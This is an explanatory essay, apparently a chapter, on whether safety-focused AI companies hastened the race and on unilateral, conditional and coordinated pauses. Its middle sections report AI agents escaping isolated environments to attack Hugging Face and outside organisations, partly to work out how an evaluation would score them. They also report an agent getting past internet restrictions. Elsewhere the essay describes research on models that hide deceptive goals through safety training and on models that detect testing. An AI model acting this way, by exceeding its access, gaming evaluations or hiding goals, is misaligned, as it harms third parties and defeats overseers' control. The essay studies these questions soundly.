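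In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more personal account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. He decided it was a mistake to picture AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. That is a good answer to a fatalist, but the risk also depends on how many developers there are and how hard they compete, and founding Anthropic changed both.

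OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and when he launched xAI in 2023 he said he would have preferred a pause but didn't think one was realistic. Each group meant to improve on the existing companies, but none of those companies closed, so the number of competitors grew.

Supporters of OpenAI and Anthropic say the companies raised the industry's standards and produced safety research that others use. Critics say the companies added talent, money and competition, which brought the danger closer. Both could be right, in which case premise 4 depends on which effect is larger.

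### ChatGPT and the chatbot that Anthropic held back

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published evidence that language models improve predictably as developers give them more data, more compute and a larger network. A few months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, over 100 times the size of its predecessor. Amodei played a key role in developing it, according to Fast Company's *How Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei is keeping AI from spinning out of control*. Any company with enough money could now see that spending it on data, compute and larger networks was a way to build better models. By the end of 2021, Huawei, DeepMind, and Microsoft working with Nvidia had all announced language models larger than GPT-3.

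Safety research helped turn these models into products. Christiano and his colleagues had developed training on human feedback partly so that AI would do what people intended. The method made language models more helpful and less offensive, and other companies adopted it, as the first reading predicts. It also made the models pleasant enough to sell, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In the summer of 2022 it finished training one far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. He kept testing it internally instead of releasing it, partly because he didn't want to trigger a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off the race anyway. The article says the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I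 suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

Rivals responded to ChatGPT within weeks. Google's managers treated it as an emergency, and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot. Microsoft had just agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI and was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". This was a clear example of a race effect caused by a company founded to keep AI safe.

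Anthropic held back its chatbot, but OpenAI started the race anyway. OpenAI existed because its founders had accepted the inevitability argument, and its product came out of a line of research that Amodei had helped to lead. Believers in that argument can take the episode as proof that restraint is useless, but the rival that made Anthropic's restraint look futile was partly the work of earlier careful developers. Anthropic also didn't announce that it was holding back, so its restraint could hardly set an example.

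For years, people worried about AI had wanted regulators to notice its risks. Time observes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to them, and in July 2023 Amodei was explaining them to the US Senate.

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. A year later, Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available AI system. Time's *Anthropic's CEO on Being an Underdog, AI Safety, and Economic Inequality* calls the next major release, in June 2024, the company's "latest broadside" in the race. In the interview, Amodei said that if larger models stopped getting better, it would in some ways be good for the world because everyone would be restrained at once. He called whether this happens mostly "a fact of nature." He was right that nobody chooses whether larger models work better, but Anthropic did choose to train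 them.

### How safety policies spread

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards each would require. If a model became too capable for the safeguards Anthropic had ready, the company would hold it back or stop training. Amodei hoped the policy would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding regulation, a strategy he calls a "race to the top".

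Much of what he hoped for happened. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish similar policies. In 2025, SB 53 required the largest developers in California to publish them. One company's voluntary commitment had become law in about two years, which is strong evidence that the industry's standards rose.

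The safety policies at OpenAI and Google are weaker evidence that Anthropic had to be at the frontier to raise safety standards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had helped develop the idea of such policies while operating under an earlier name. The British government was also asking companies for safety policies that autumn, before its own summit. OpenAI and Google might have published theirs even if Anthropic had been a research institute with nothing to sell.

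In a reply to a critic, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. He describes one of these forces in his November essay. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

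In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this method but suspects it may mislead. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rival companies may overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company in second place can lead the race to the top.

Anthropic's research also gives the first reading some support. In 2023, Vox watched a team led by Evan Hubinger plan a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, with a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and a secret one, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether ordinary training would remove the deception. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that hidden bad behaviour of this kind survived standard safety training in the models they tested, and was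 most persistent in the largest ones. Anyone working only with small models could have missed how hard it was to remove. Researchers elsewhere have built on the work, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results.

Hubinger's experiments at Anthropic needed a large model, but a company some distance behind the frontier could probably have done most of them. It might have struggled to pay for them, though, because customers and investors prefer the leaders.

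### What happened to the pledge to stop

The most valuable part of Anthropic's original scaling policy was its promise to stop training. Keeping such a promise could leave a company behind its competitors, whereas a rule about testing takes up some staff and time. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Fortune (2026) describes it as a commitment never to train a system unless the company could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead.

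Kaplan was applying the inevitability argument to Anthropic's own safeguard. If the company needn't stop when rivals are close behind, its promise no longer applies in the situation it was made for, since a company without close rivals loses little by stopping. The competition that had helped spread safety policies was now weakening them. OpenAI had already loosened its own policy in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

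Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, included the change in a list of charges against Anthropic that Mowshowitz discusses. He also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for complying with the law, with no binding rules about how it uses AI internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a rule written in 2023 may require safeguards that prove useless and miss ones that matter. But if the company may relax a rule under pressure, outsiders can't rely on it, and neither can rivals deciding whether to match it.

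### Rogue agents in the summer of 2026

Over three days in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. KMUW's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 agents had used a software flaw to escape from environments meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR investigated in August and found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how an evaluation would score them. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to discover that its agents were probably responsible.

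Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later backed away from that explanation. Amodei has since agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better.

In these incidents, two companies founded to make AI safer had built agents that attacked outsiders, and one of the companies didn't notice for days. The inevitability argument assumes that the careless developer is someone else. The attacks did limited damage, and the developers could still shut the agents down, so these were not uncontrollable systems in the full sense. But the attacks are evidence against the assumption that a safety-minded founder is enough to make s, the risk from a company's own system, much lower than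 anyone else's.

Part of the pattern may come from openness, since companies that look hard for such incidents and publish them will appear to have more of them. OpenAI let METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face attack. A secretive company could have had worse incidents that nobody knows about. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told NPR that nobody outside the industry could confirm what Anthropic said about the danger. This lack of outside confirmation also makes it hard to compare careful companies with careless ones.

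### The pauses

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

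OpenAI took these steps without waiting for others to match them. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had written early in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to Fortune (2026), he also favours voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. One would hope to hear this from a careful developer, but it came eleven years after OpenAI's founders set out to make the technology safe, and the company was reacting to its own failures.

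Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August. In September, when NPR asked Clark why a worried company didn't simply slow down, he answered that Anthropic had done so "multiple times in our history". He didn't say what it had slowed, when, or for how long. He said the real difficulty was collective action, because one company's restraint wouldn't relieve the pressure on the whole industry.

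On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling the delay "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He promised to extend it if progress on safety was too slow. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

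Six weeks is a long time in a close race, but the delay was small compared with how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR had recently examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Even if the delay had stopped all progress at Anthropic for six weeks, which it didn't, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

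Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think six weeks would ruin the company.

Amodei's best example of useful restraint is from earlier in the year, when Anthropic delayed the general release of its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking. It had the models in February but until June offered them only to a limited set of partners, so that those partners could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He thinks this probably used up much of a lead of several months, and he concedes that Anthropic could have managed it better. Premise 3 depends on someone using a lead to protect other people, and this is a modest case of a company doing so. A less scrupulous developer that reached that level first might have sold the models to everyone at once.

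The example has limits. Mythos was a controllable product that people might misuse, so the head start protected companies against human hackers, not against an AI that had escaped its developer. The weaknesses needed fixing urgently because AI companies, including Anthropic, had made hacking much easier.

### Safety "from second place"

According to Shapira, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, wrote on 29 September that "you can't do safety from second place". The White House had just announced a voluntary safety accord with the leading AI companies. Calvin included her remark in his charges because it turns a promise to be careful at the frontier into a reason to stay ahead of everyone else.

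Heck could sensibly have meant that a company in front can hold back a dangerous model before anybody else has one, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or that it can get the attention of governments and recruits. But Anthropic was second or lower when it published the scaling policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied, and Hubinger's work on deception dates from the same period. If every safety-minded company believes that only the leader can do safety, each has to overtake the others, which makes them as dangerous to one another as any careless rival.

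Several of Anthropic's own researchers have come to doubt the strategy. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on the first stage of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

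*Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a translation of his posts in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, explains how he thinks the two companies differ. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take, and said that anyone who wants to rush through alignment should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists.

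Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He worried about what would happen next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. He left before his Anthropic shares vested, so he gave up money to say this, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

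Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He thought the company was trying its best, but admitted that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. That admission matters more to the inevitability argument than the resignation does, because the company had joined the frontier to make powerful AI safe and, after five years, could not say how it would do so.

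Another former Anthropic researcher, Shaya Zarkesh, published an open letter to his old colleagues on 1 December. *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his view that Anthropic keeps pushing the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He worries that this gives the company an incentive to think badly of its rivals, especially Altman, because it would lose its main reason for trying to beat OpenAI if it came to believe that OpenAI was careful. He also thinks the race to the top has failed for lack of contact, since Anthropic can't easily set an example for rivals it has alienated.

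Zarkesh praised Anthropic's research, its work on regulation and the sacrifices it had made for safety, and he admitted that he himself had been prejudiced against Altman. But he left partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

Others have left for similar reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma complained of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Two key members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to steer AI far smarter than people, quit in 2024, saying the company put financial gain ahead of reducing the danger. People who resign are not a fair sample of the staff. Thousands have stayed, but they aren't neutral either, because their salaries and shares depend on their company's success.

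### Would the danger have come as soon without them?

Nobody can know how AI would have developed since 2015 without OpenAI or Anthropic. Somebody would very probably have built something like ChatGPT, since Google invented the transformer in 2017 and had a capable chatbot by 2021. But Google was in no hurry to release its chatbot, partly because it feared for its reputation. Something like ChatGPT might therefore have arrived a few months or several years later, and Google might have quietly kept its lead without a dozen competitors trying to catch up.

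Anthropic's effect is even harder to estimate. Some of the billions invested in it would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or another rival, so Anthropic added less money to the race than it raised. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would have kept improving models there, but they might also have made the company more careful. Their departure created another safety-minded company, but it also removed many safety-minded people from OpenAI, which the founders were worried about.

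An earlier start could have helped by using up some of the hardware overhang, leaving less room for sudden progress later. But the boom that followed ChatGPT is funding much of the improvement in chips, so the companies may have brought the danger closer without slowing the later stages.

In the earlier example of delay, researchers had ten years and a 10% chance each year of finding a reliable way to control AI, which left a 35% chance of not finding one in time. If careful companies make the dangerous system arrive sooner, their safety research has to raise the yearly chance enough to make up for the lost years.

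| How much sooner the dangerous system arrives | Yearly chance of finding control needed to keep the risk at 35% |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years | 12.3% |
| 5 years | 19% |
| 7 years | 29.6% |

A company that shortens the time left for safety research by one year has to make that research only about a tenth more productive to make up for the loss, but if it shortens the time by seven years, it has to make the research about three times as productive. Reasonable people can disagree about how much time OpenAI and Anthropic took away and how much they improved the research, so they can look at the same history and reach opposite conclusions about whether the companies were very beneficial or disastrous.

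When safety-minded companies build AI, they also affect what other people think is acceptable. Liron Shapira has argued that when a company so openly afraid of AI builds it anyway, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) also reports the view of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He thinks Anthropic is well placed to work on the problem, but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Anthropic's leaders say something similar, which leaves open whether their example has made it less likely that everyone will hold back.

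The companies have a lot of money at stake in the first reading, because a business deserves customers, recruits and lenient regulators if it raises everyone's standards, but not if it brings a catastrophe closer. In 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic completed the largest stock market flotation on record, raising $81 billion. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman quoted by Curi and colleagues, warns that the technology industry has a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

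Albergotti, who has spent years judging corporate claims, believes that Clark and Amodei mean what they say. Amodei can also point to choices that cost Anthropic money, such as biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them to promote their own products. But sincere people can misjudge a question when one answer would mean that their life's work has done harm.

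The columnist Parmy Olson calls Anthropic's reasoning circular and unfalsifiable. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, she asks why an explosion in AI capability would make everyone safer just because the supposed good guys got there first. Anthropic can say that the race to the top is working if rivals copy its policies, and that the world needs a careful company at the frontier more than ever if they ignore them. Amodei has said he would stop if he believed that nobody could build AI safely, which would be a reason to give up premise 2. Neither he nor Altman has said what evidence would convince him that joining the race had made it more dangerous.

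## Should careful developers stop alone, stop together or carry on?

A company already at the frontier could leave for good, stop for a few months to see whether its rivals follow, press for an agreement that stops everyone, or carry on building. In autumn 2026, people who broadly agreed about the danger argued in public over these options. The argument began with Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA*.

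### Alexander's case against walking away

As Alexander defines SURA, people stop unilaterally and raise awareness "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in his reply, along with three claims that Alexander attributes to the position:

1. A company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it.
2. Employees who take alignment seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
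3. A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to race on.

Alexander supports Plan A, the global pause, but thinks it probably won't happen. He expects that in many of the futures where things go well, Plan A will have failed and the careful companies' Plan C will have worked. Plan A needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and technology to detect cheating, while Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment. If those people quit and the careful companies close, Plan A may become more likely, but the world will be in worse shape if Plan A fails.

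Suppose, using invented numbers, that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of survival. If Plan A doesn't happen, Plan C will, with a 75% chance of survival. The overall chance of survival is then 77%. If a campaign for SURA raises the chance of Plan A to 15% but cuts the chance of surviving Plan C to 65%, the overall chance falls to about 70%. To break even, the campaign would have to raise the chance of Plan A to 40%.

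The answer changes for someone who thinks Plan C is nearly hopeless. If Plan C offers only a 15% chance of survival and the campaign cuts that in the same proportion, to 13%, the campaign raises the overall chance of survival from 23% to about 25%. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander accepts that SURA could make sense for people who think alignment is very unlikely to work under Plan C. The disagreement about tactics is therefore partly about how hard alignment is.

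### What one more resignation does

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that Plan A may well fail, so the fallback matters. He also accepts that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it. But hardly anyone expects that to happen, and he says only a minority of people worried about AI accept even a weak version of SURA. An employee's decision therefore depends on what one more resignation would do. Mowshowitz thinks reasonable versions of SURA probably help both plans, though he admits he can't be sure about Plan C.

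A public resignation can help Plan A by alarming voters and politicians, and Plan C by making colleagues who stay take the danger more seriously or say what they already believe. When Coxon left Anthropic, Hubinger, who was staying, publicly agreed with him by the next day, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The effect must depend on the job, though. A company slows down a little when it loses a researcher who makes models more capable, but if someone who monitors models for deception leaves, it may replace them with a person who worries less. Alexander's second claim covers both employees, but his objection is much more convincing for the one who monitors models.

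Mowshowitz also argues that the world as a whole should campaign for a pause and prepare for failure, but that not everyone has to do both. One group can campaign while another does alignment research.

He thinks advancing capabilities obviously uses up time, and that the dispute is over how much time and how valuable it is. If a careful company's work brought the dangerous system two months closer every year, five years of it would use up ten months, which could be more than the entire lead Plan C relies on.

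The third claim is about countries. If the United States slowed down alone, China could narrow the gap, which would leave Americans less room to slow down later, when the systems are more dangerous. But a country, unlike a company, can restrict a rival's supply of chips while it slows its own developers. Oliver Habryka went further in his exchange with Alexander, saying that a government should be willing to risk war if a foreign laboratory was working towards superintelligence. Alexander replied that this would matter in only a small fraction of cases, where the American government took alignment very seriously and China didn't.

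The size of America's lead is also disputed. Mowshowitz thinks China is further behind than Dario Amodei does, especially if Chinese companies had to push the frontier themselves instead of following others. But in July the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored within three points of the leading American model on one widely used index. In *AI #177 Part 2*, Mowshowitz presumed that this score overstated the model's abilities.

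### A pause with a way back

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, defends a limited or conditional pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he says that Alexander attacked a weak version of stopping alone, and that Alexander admits this late in his own essay.

In his version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research. It could stop only its frontier training runs, or small-scale experiments as well. The company defines the pause by its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that suits everybody. It offers to revise the definition later so that other companies and countries can join. Staff move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If others don't follow, the company starts training again.

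Most of Alexander's objection doesn't apply to this plan. The company keeps its careful employees, its customers and perhaps part of its lead, so it can still attempt Plan C if nobody follows.

Irving argues that a conditional pause isn't always easier for a company to accept than an unconditional one, even though the company can get out of it. A conditional pause commits managers to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing and why, and he says companies tend not to act on such evidence.

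Suppose a company has promised to resume in March unless its main rival also stops. In February, the rival postpones its largest training run but continues with small experiments and orders more chips. The alignment team may say this counts as stopping, while the sales team may say it plainly doesn't. An order to start no training runs before March would have been a bigger sacrifice, but nobody would have had to interpret it.

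The company could tie its promise to something easier to observe, such as a public announcement by the rival. But the rival could announce a pause the day before the deadline and quietly resume a week later.

### Three months out of a six-month lead

What a company gives up by pausing depends on how it would otherwise have used its lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead and plans to spend all six months on safety work just before it builds a dangerous system, as Plan C requires. It is now considering a three-month pause, which it would also spend on safety work.

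| What happens | Safety work now | Lead left for safety work at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't pause | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| It pauses, and rivals follow at once | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| It pauses, and rivals follow a month later | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| It pauses, and rivals don't follow | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| The same, but rivals go 50% faster by taking its staff and customers | 3 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |

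If rivals ignore the pause but don't speed up, the company has as much time for safety work as before, but it uses three months of that time now instead of at the end. This is a loss if months at the end are more useful. They may well be, because researchers could then study systems close to the dangerous level and get more help from AI.

If a month at the end is worth two months now, the company has the equivalent of 12 months if it doesn't pause, 15 if it pauses and rivals follow at once, and 9 if it pauses and they don't. Pausing is then better only if the chance that rivals follow is above 50%. If a month at the end is worth four months now, that chance has to be above 75%.

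The company would lose less by pausing if it could resume when nobody followed, as Irving suggests. If it could tell after one month that nobody was following, and resumed, it would have the equivalent of 11 months instead of 9. It should then pause if the chance of rivals following at once is above 25%. But this only works if the company can judge correctly within a month what its rivals are doing, which Irving thinks companies find very hard.

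The calculation also assumes that the company would stop at the end. It might not, since investors would be watching a rival catch up, and Anthropic has already withdrawn a promise to stop in much the same circumstances. Suppose a month's pause at the end is worth twice as much as a month's pause now. If there is only a 50% chance that the company would use its lead for safety, the two are worth the same on average. In that case, the company loses nothing by pausing now, even if nobody follows, provided that rivals don't speed up.

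A pause by a company in second or third place wouldn't directly delay the first dangerous system, because the leader would build that anyway. The company would also have no lead to give up, so its decision would depend almost entirely on how it expected others to react.

### "If everyone else did"

Several leaders of AI companies have said they would welcome a pause if everyone joined. In a Bloomberg interview at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate one if he knew that every company and country would pause. He added that the coordination would be hard (clip played in Shapira, *Special Report*).

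In June 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument in a post about AI that improves itself. It supported having the option of a pause but said it couldn't pause alone, because less cautious developers would overtake it. Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, accuses the company of wanting people to discuss an option it doesn't plan to take. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter piece, points out that a promise that applies only if every rival makes it too may never have to be kept. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's argument leaves out how a lone pause could affect everyone else.

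These critics are right that a company gives up nothing by saying it would stop if everyone else did. But such a promise could be valuable under the right arrangement. Each company could sign the same agreement and give it to a third party, and the agreement would take effect only when the last company had signed, so nobody would have to stop first. A company that refused to sign would also reveal that it had some reason for continuing besides the fact that others were.

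Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. He suspects Amodei would still say no. If so, the risk of losing to a less careful rival isn't Amodei's only reason for carrying on.

Another approach bases pauses on test results instead of judgments about rivals. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal for frontier developers, would have each company test its models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain research whenever one fails. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work. They would all resume only after the capability has been analysed, precautions are in place and agreed safety thresholds are met. In the simplest of its four versions, the scheme is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

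This would spare managers from guessing what a rival intends. It would also make it easier to report a dangerous result honestly, because the company that reported it wouldn't be the only one to stop. But a company could avoid a pause by running easy tests, and its competitors could refuse to stop for a danger found in another company's model. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which makes a passing result hard to trust.

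### Pacing instead of pausing

Amodei proposes slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry had no need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself over safety and security concerns.

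The easiest of these steps has already proved difficult. Mowshowitz reports that companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, haven't given them the full access of an employee. An evaluator who can't see everything may still catch careless mistakes, but is less likely to catch a company that is hiding something.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he asks Congress to pass three bills on the subject. He also wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and leaves individual states free to demand more.

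The essay's most concrete limit is a waiting period. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and he wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, because AI may soon be able to build its own successor.

Such a wait would matter most when progress was fastest. If each generation took six months to build the next, a 90-day wait would make the cycle 50% longer. If AI had cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would lengthen it to four, so ten generations would take 40 months instead of 10. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, they would take about 15 months. The real effect would be smaller in each case, because developers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

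Anthropic's rule exempts alignment, security and safety research, which makes sense because the company wants the extra time for this work. But Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research. A project that teaches a model to follow complicated instructions, for example, might make it both safer and more capable.

The newsletter also questions Anthropic's delay to its next training run, because nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The one piece of better evidence is Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its models from theft. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so even this critic believes the company delayed something. Governments could build on that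 by requiring companies, under penalty, to report the start of each frontier training run, although this would do little about a company willing to break the law.

### What slowing down involves

In his November lectures and the podcast that Mowshowitz summarises, Paul Christiano proposes that developers pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready for more capable systems. In the meantime, he wants them to concentrate on speeding up security and alignment work. He sees a meaningful risk of an AI takeover even in the next 6 to 12 months.

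Christiano puts security first because he worries that thieves would steal a system while its developer held it back for safety. He also thinks companies' risk assessments and governments' oversight may not be good enough to detect problems in time to respond.

This gives a company a reason to pause that doesn't depend on its rivals. In the earlier example, a six-month lead would be useless if thieves could steal the model as soon as the company held it back. If the company spent three months on security and no rival paused too, its lead would shrink to three months, but it could use that time.

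One company can also pause algorithmic research more easily than the parties to a treaty can, because it already knows what its own researchers are doing.

People who want to carry on sometimes reply that AI will soon do most of the alignment research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* answers that how much time the AI has will still matter. The essay also asks what opponents of restraint would do if humanity could survive only by slowing down a great deal. It argues that if they accept this as a realistic possibility, their position for that case amounts to "our plan is to die". Even if a company can reasonably think it doesn't need to stop today, having no way to stop is much harder to justify.

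### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published Plan A in the summer of 2026. Plan A describes what the group thinks people should do, whereas *AI 2027* described what it feared would happen. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that the people behind the plan include Ryan Greenblatt, who came second among 413 entries in a contest for forecasting AI in 2025. Alexander also worked on it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*. When Alexander refers to "Plan A" in the SURA debate, he means this and related plans for a global pause.

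Alexander had already set out how an agreement between the United States and China might work, in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. It is an imaginary conversation in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral one would be madness. The supporter's design has several parts:

- Each country monitors the other's data centres, on the same terms.
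- They build the means to pause before they need it.
- They agree on a red line that would start the pause, and on green lines, meaning the methods of control they would want to see before ending it.
- People carry on using existing models while the training of new ones slows down.

In the joke, the opponent never hears any of this. The joke suggests one reason Alexander thinks SURA could hurt even Plan A, which is that loud calls to stop alone may make it easier to misrepresent people who want everyone to stop together. But a lone pause could also make a mutual one more believable by showing that at least one company is willing to give something up.

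Alexander's supporter says that China has more reason than America to accept a pause because it is losing the race. That isn't obvious, because a freeze would also keep China behind. *AI breakout time*, a proposal published shortly before Trump and Xi met in September, lists several possible limits. An agreement could freeze each company where it is, let those behind catch up with the leader but go no further, ban progress past some dangerous capability, or limit how many chips any one organisation holds. China would probably prefer to catch up first, but if the agreement then collapsed, no careful American company would have a lead left for Plan C.

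In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds it odd that some people worry a pause would never end and humanity would lose the benefits of AI. She compares this to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out in case he can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so useful, and that regulating too much would do far less harm than regulating too little. Her argument is strongest if the danger is large and soon. A long delay would seem worse to somebody who thinks the risk is tiny, or who has a disease that AI might help to cure.

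### Catching a cheat

Nuclear inspectors use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its commitments. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more, so that other countries would have time to respond. An AI agreement could similarly aim to give the other parties time to respond if one of them abandoned it.

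If a forbidden training run would take a country three months on all its chips, and inspectors would notice after one, other countries would have two months to react. If the agreement left the country with a fifth of its chips, the run would take 15 months and the others would have 14. But better algorithms would shorten that time. If the compute needed fell to a third in a year, the same chips could finish the run in five months. The parties would therefore have to limit algorithmic research or keep reducing the number of chips.

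In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that training AI models and ordinary use of them should need different chips. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run finished models but aren't practical for training new ones. These chips could also be designed to run only approved models. The proposed pause would last about ten years.

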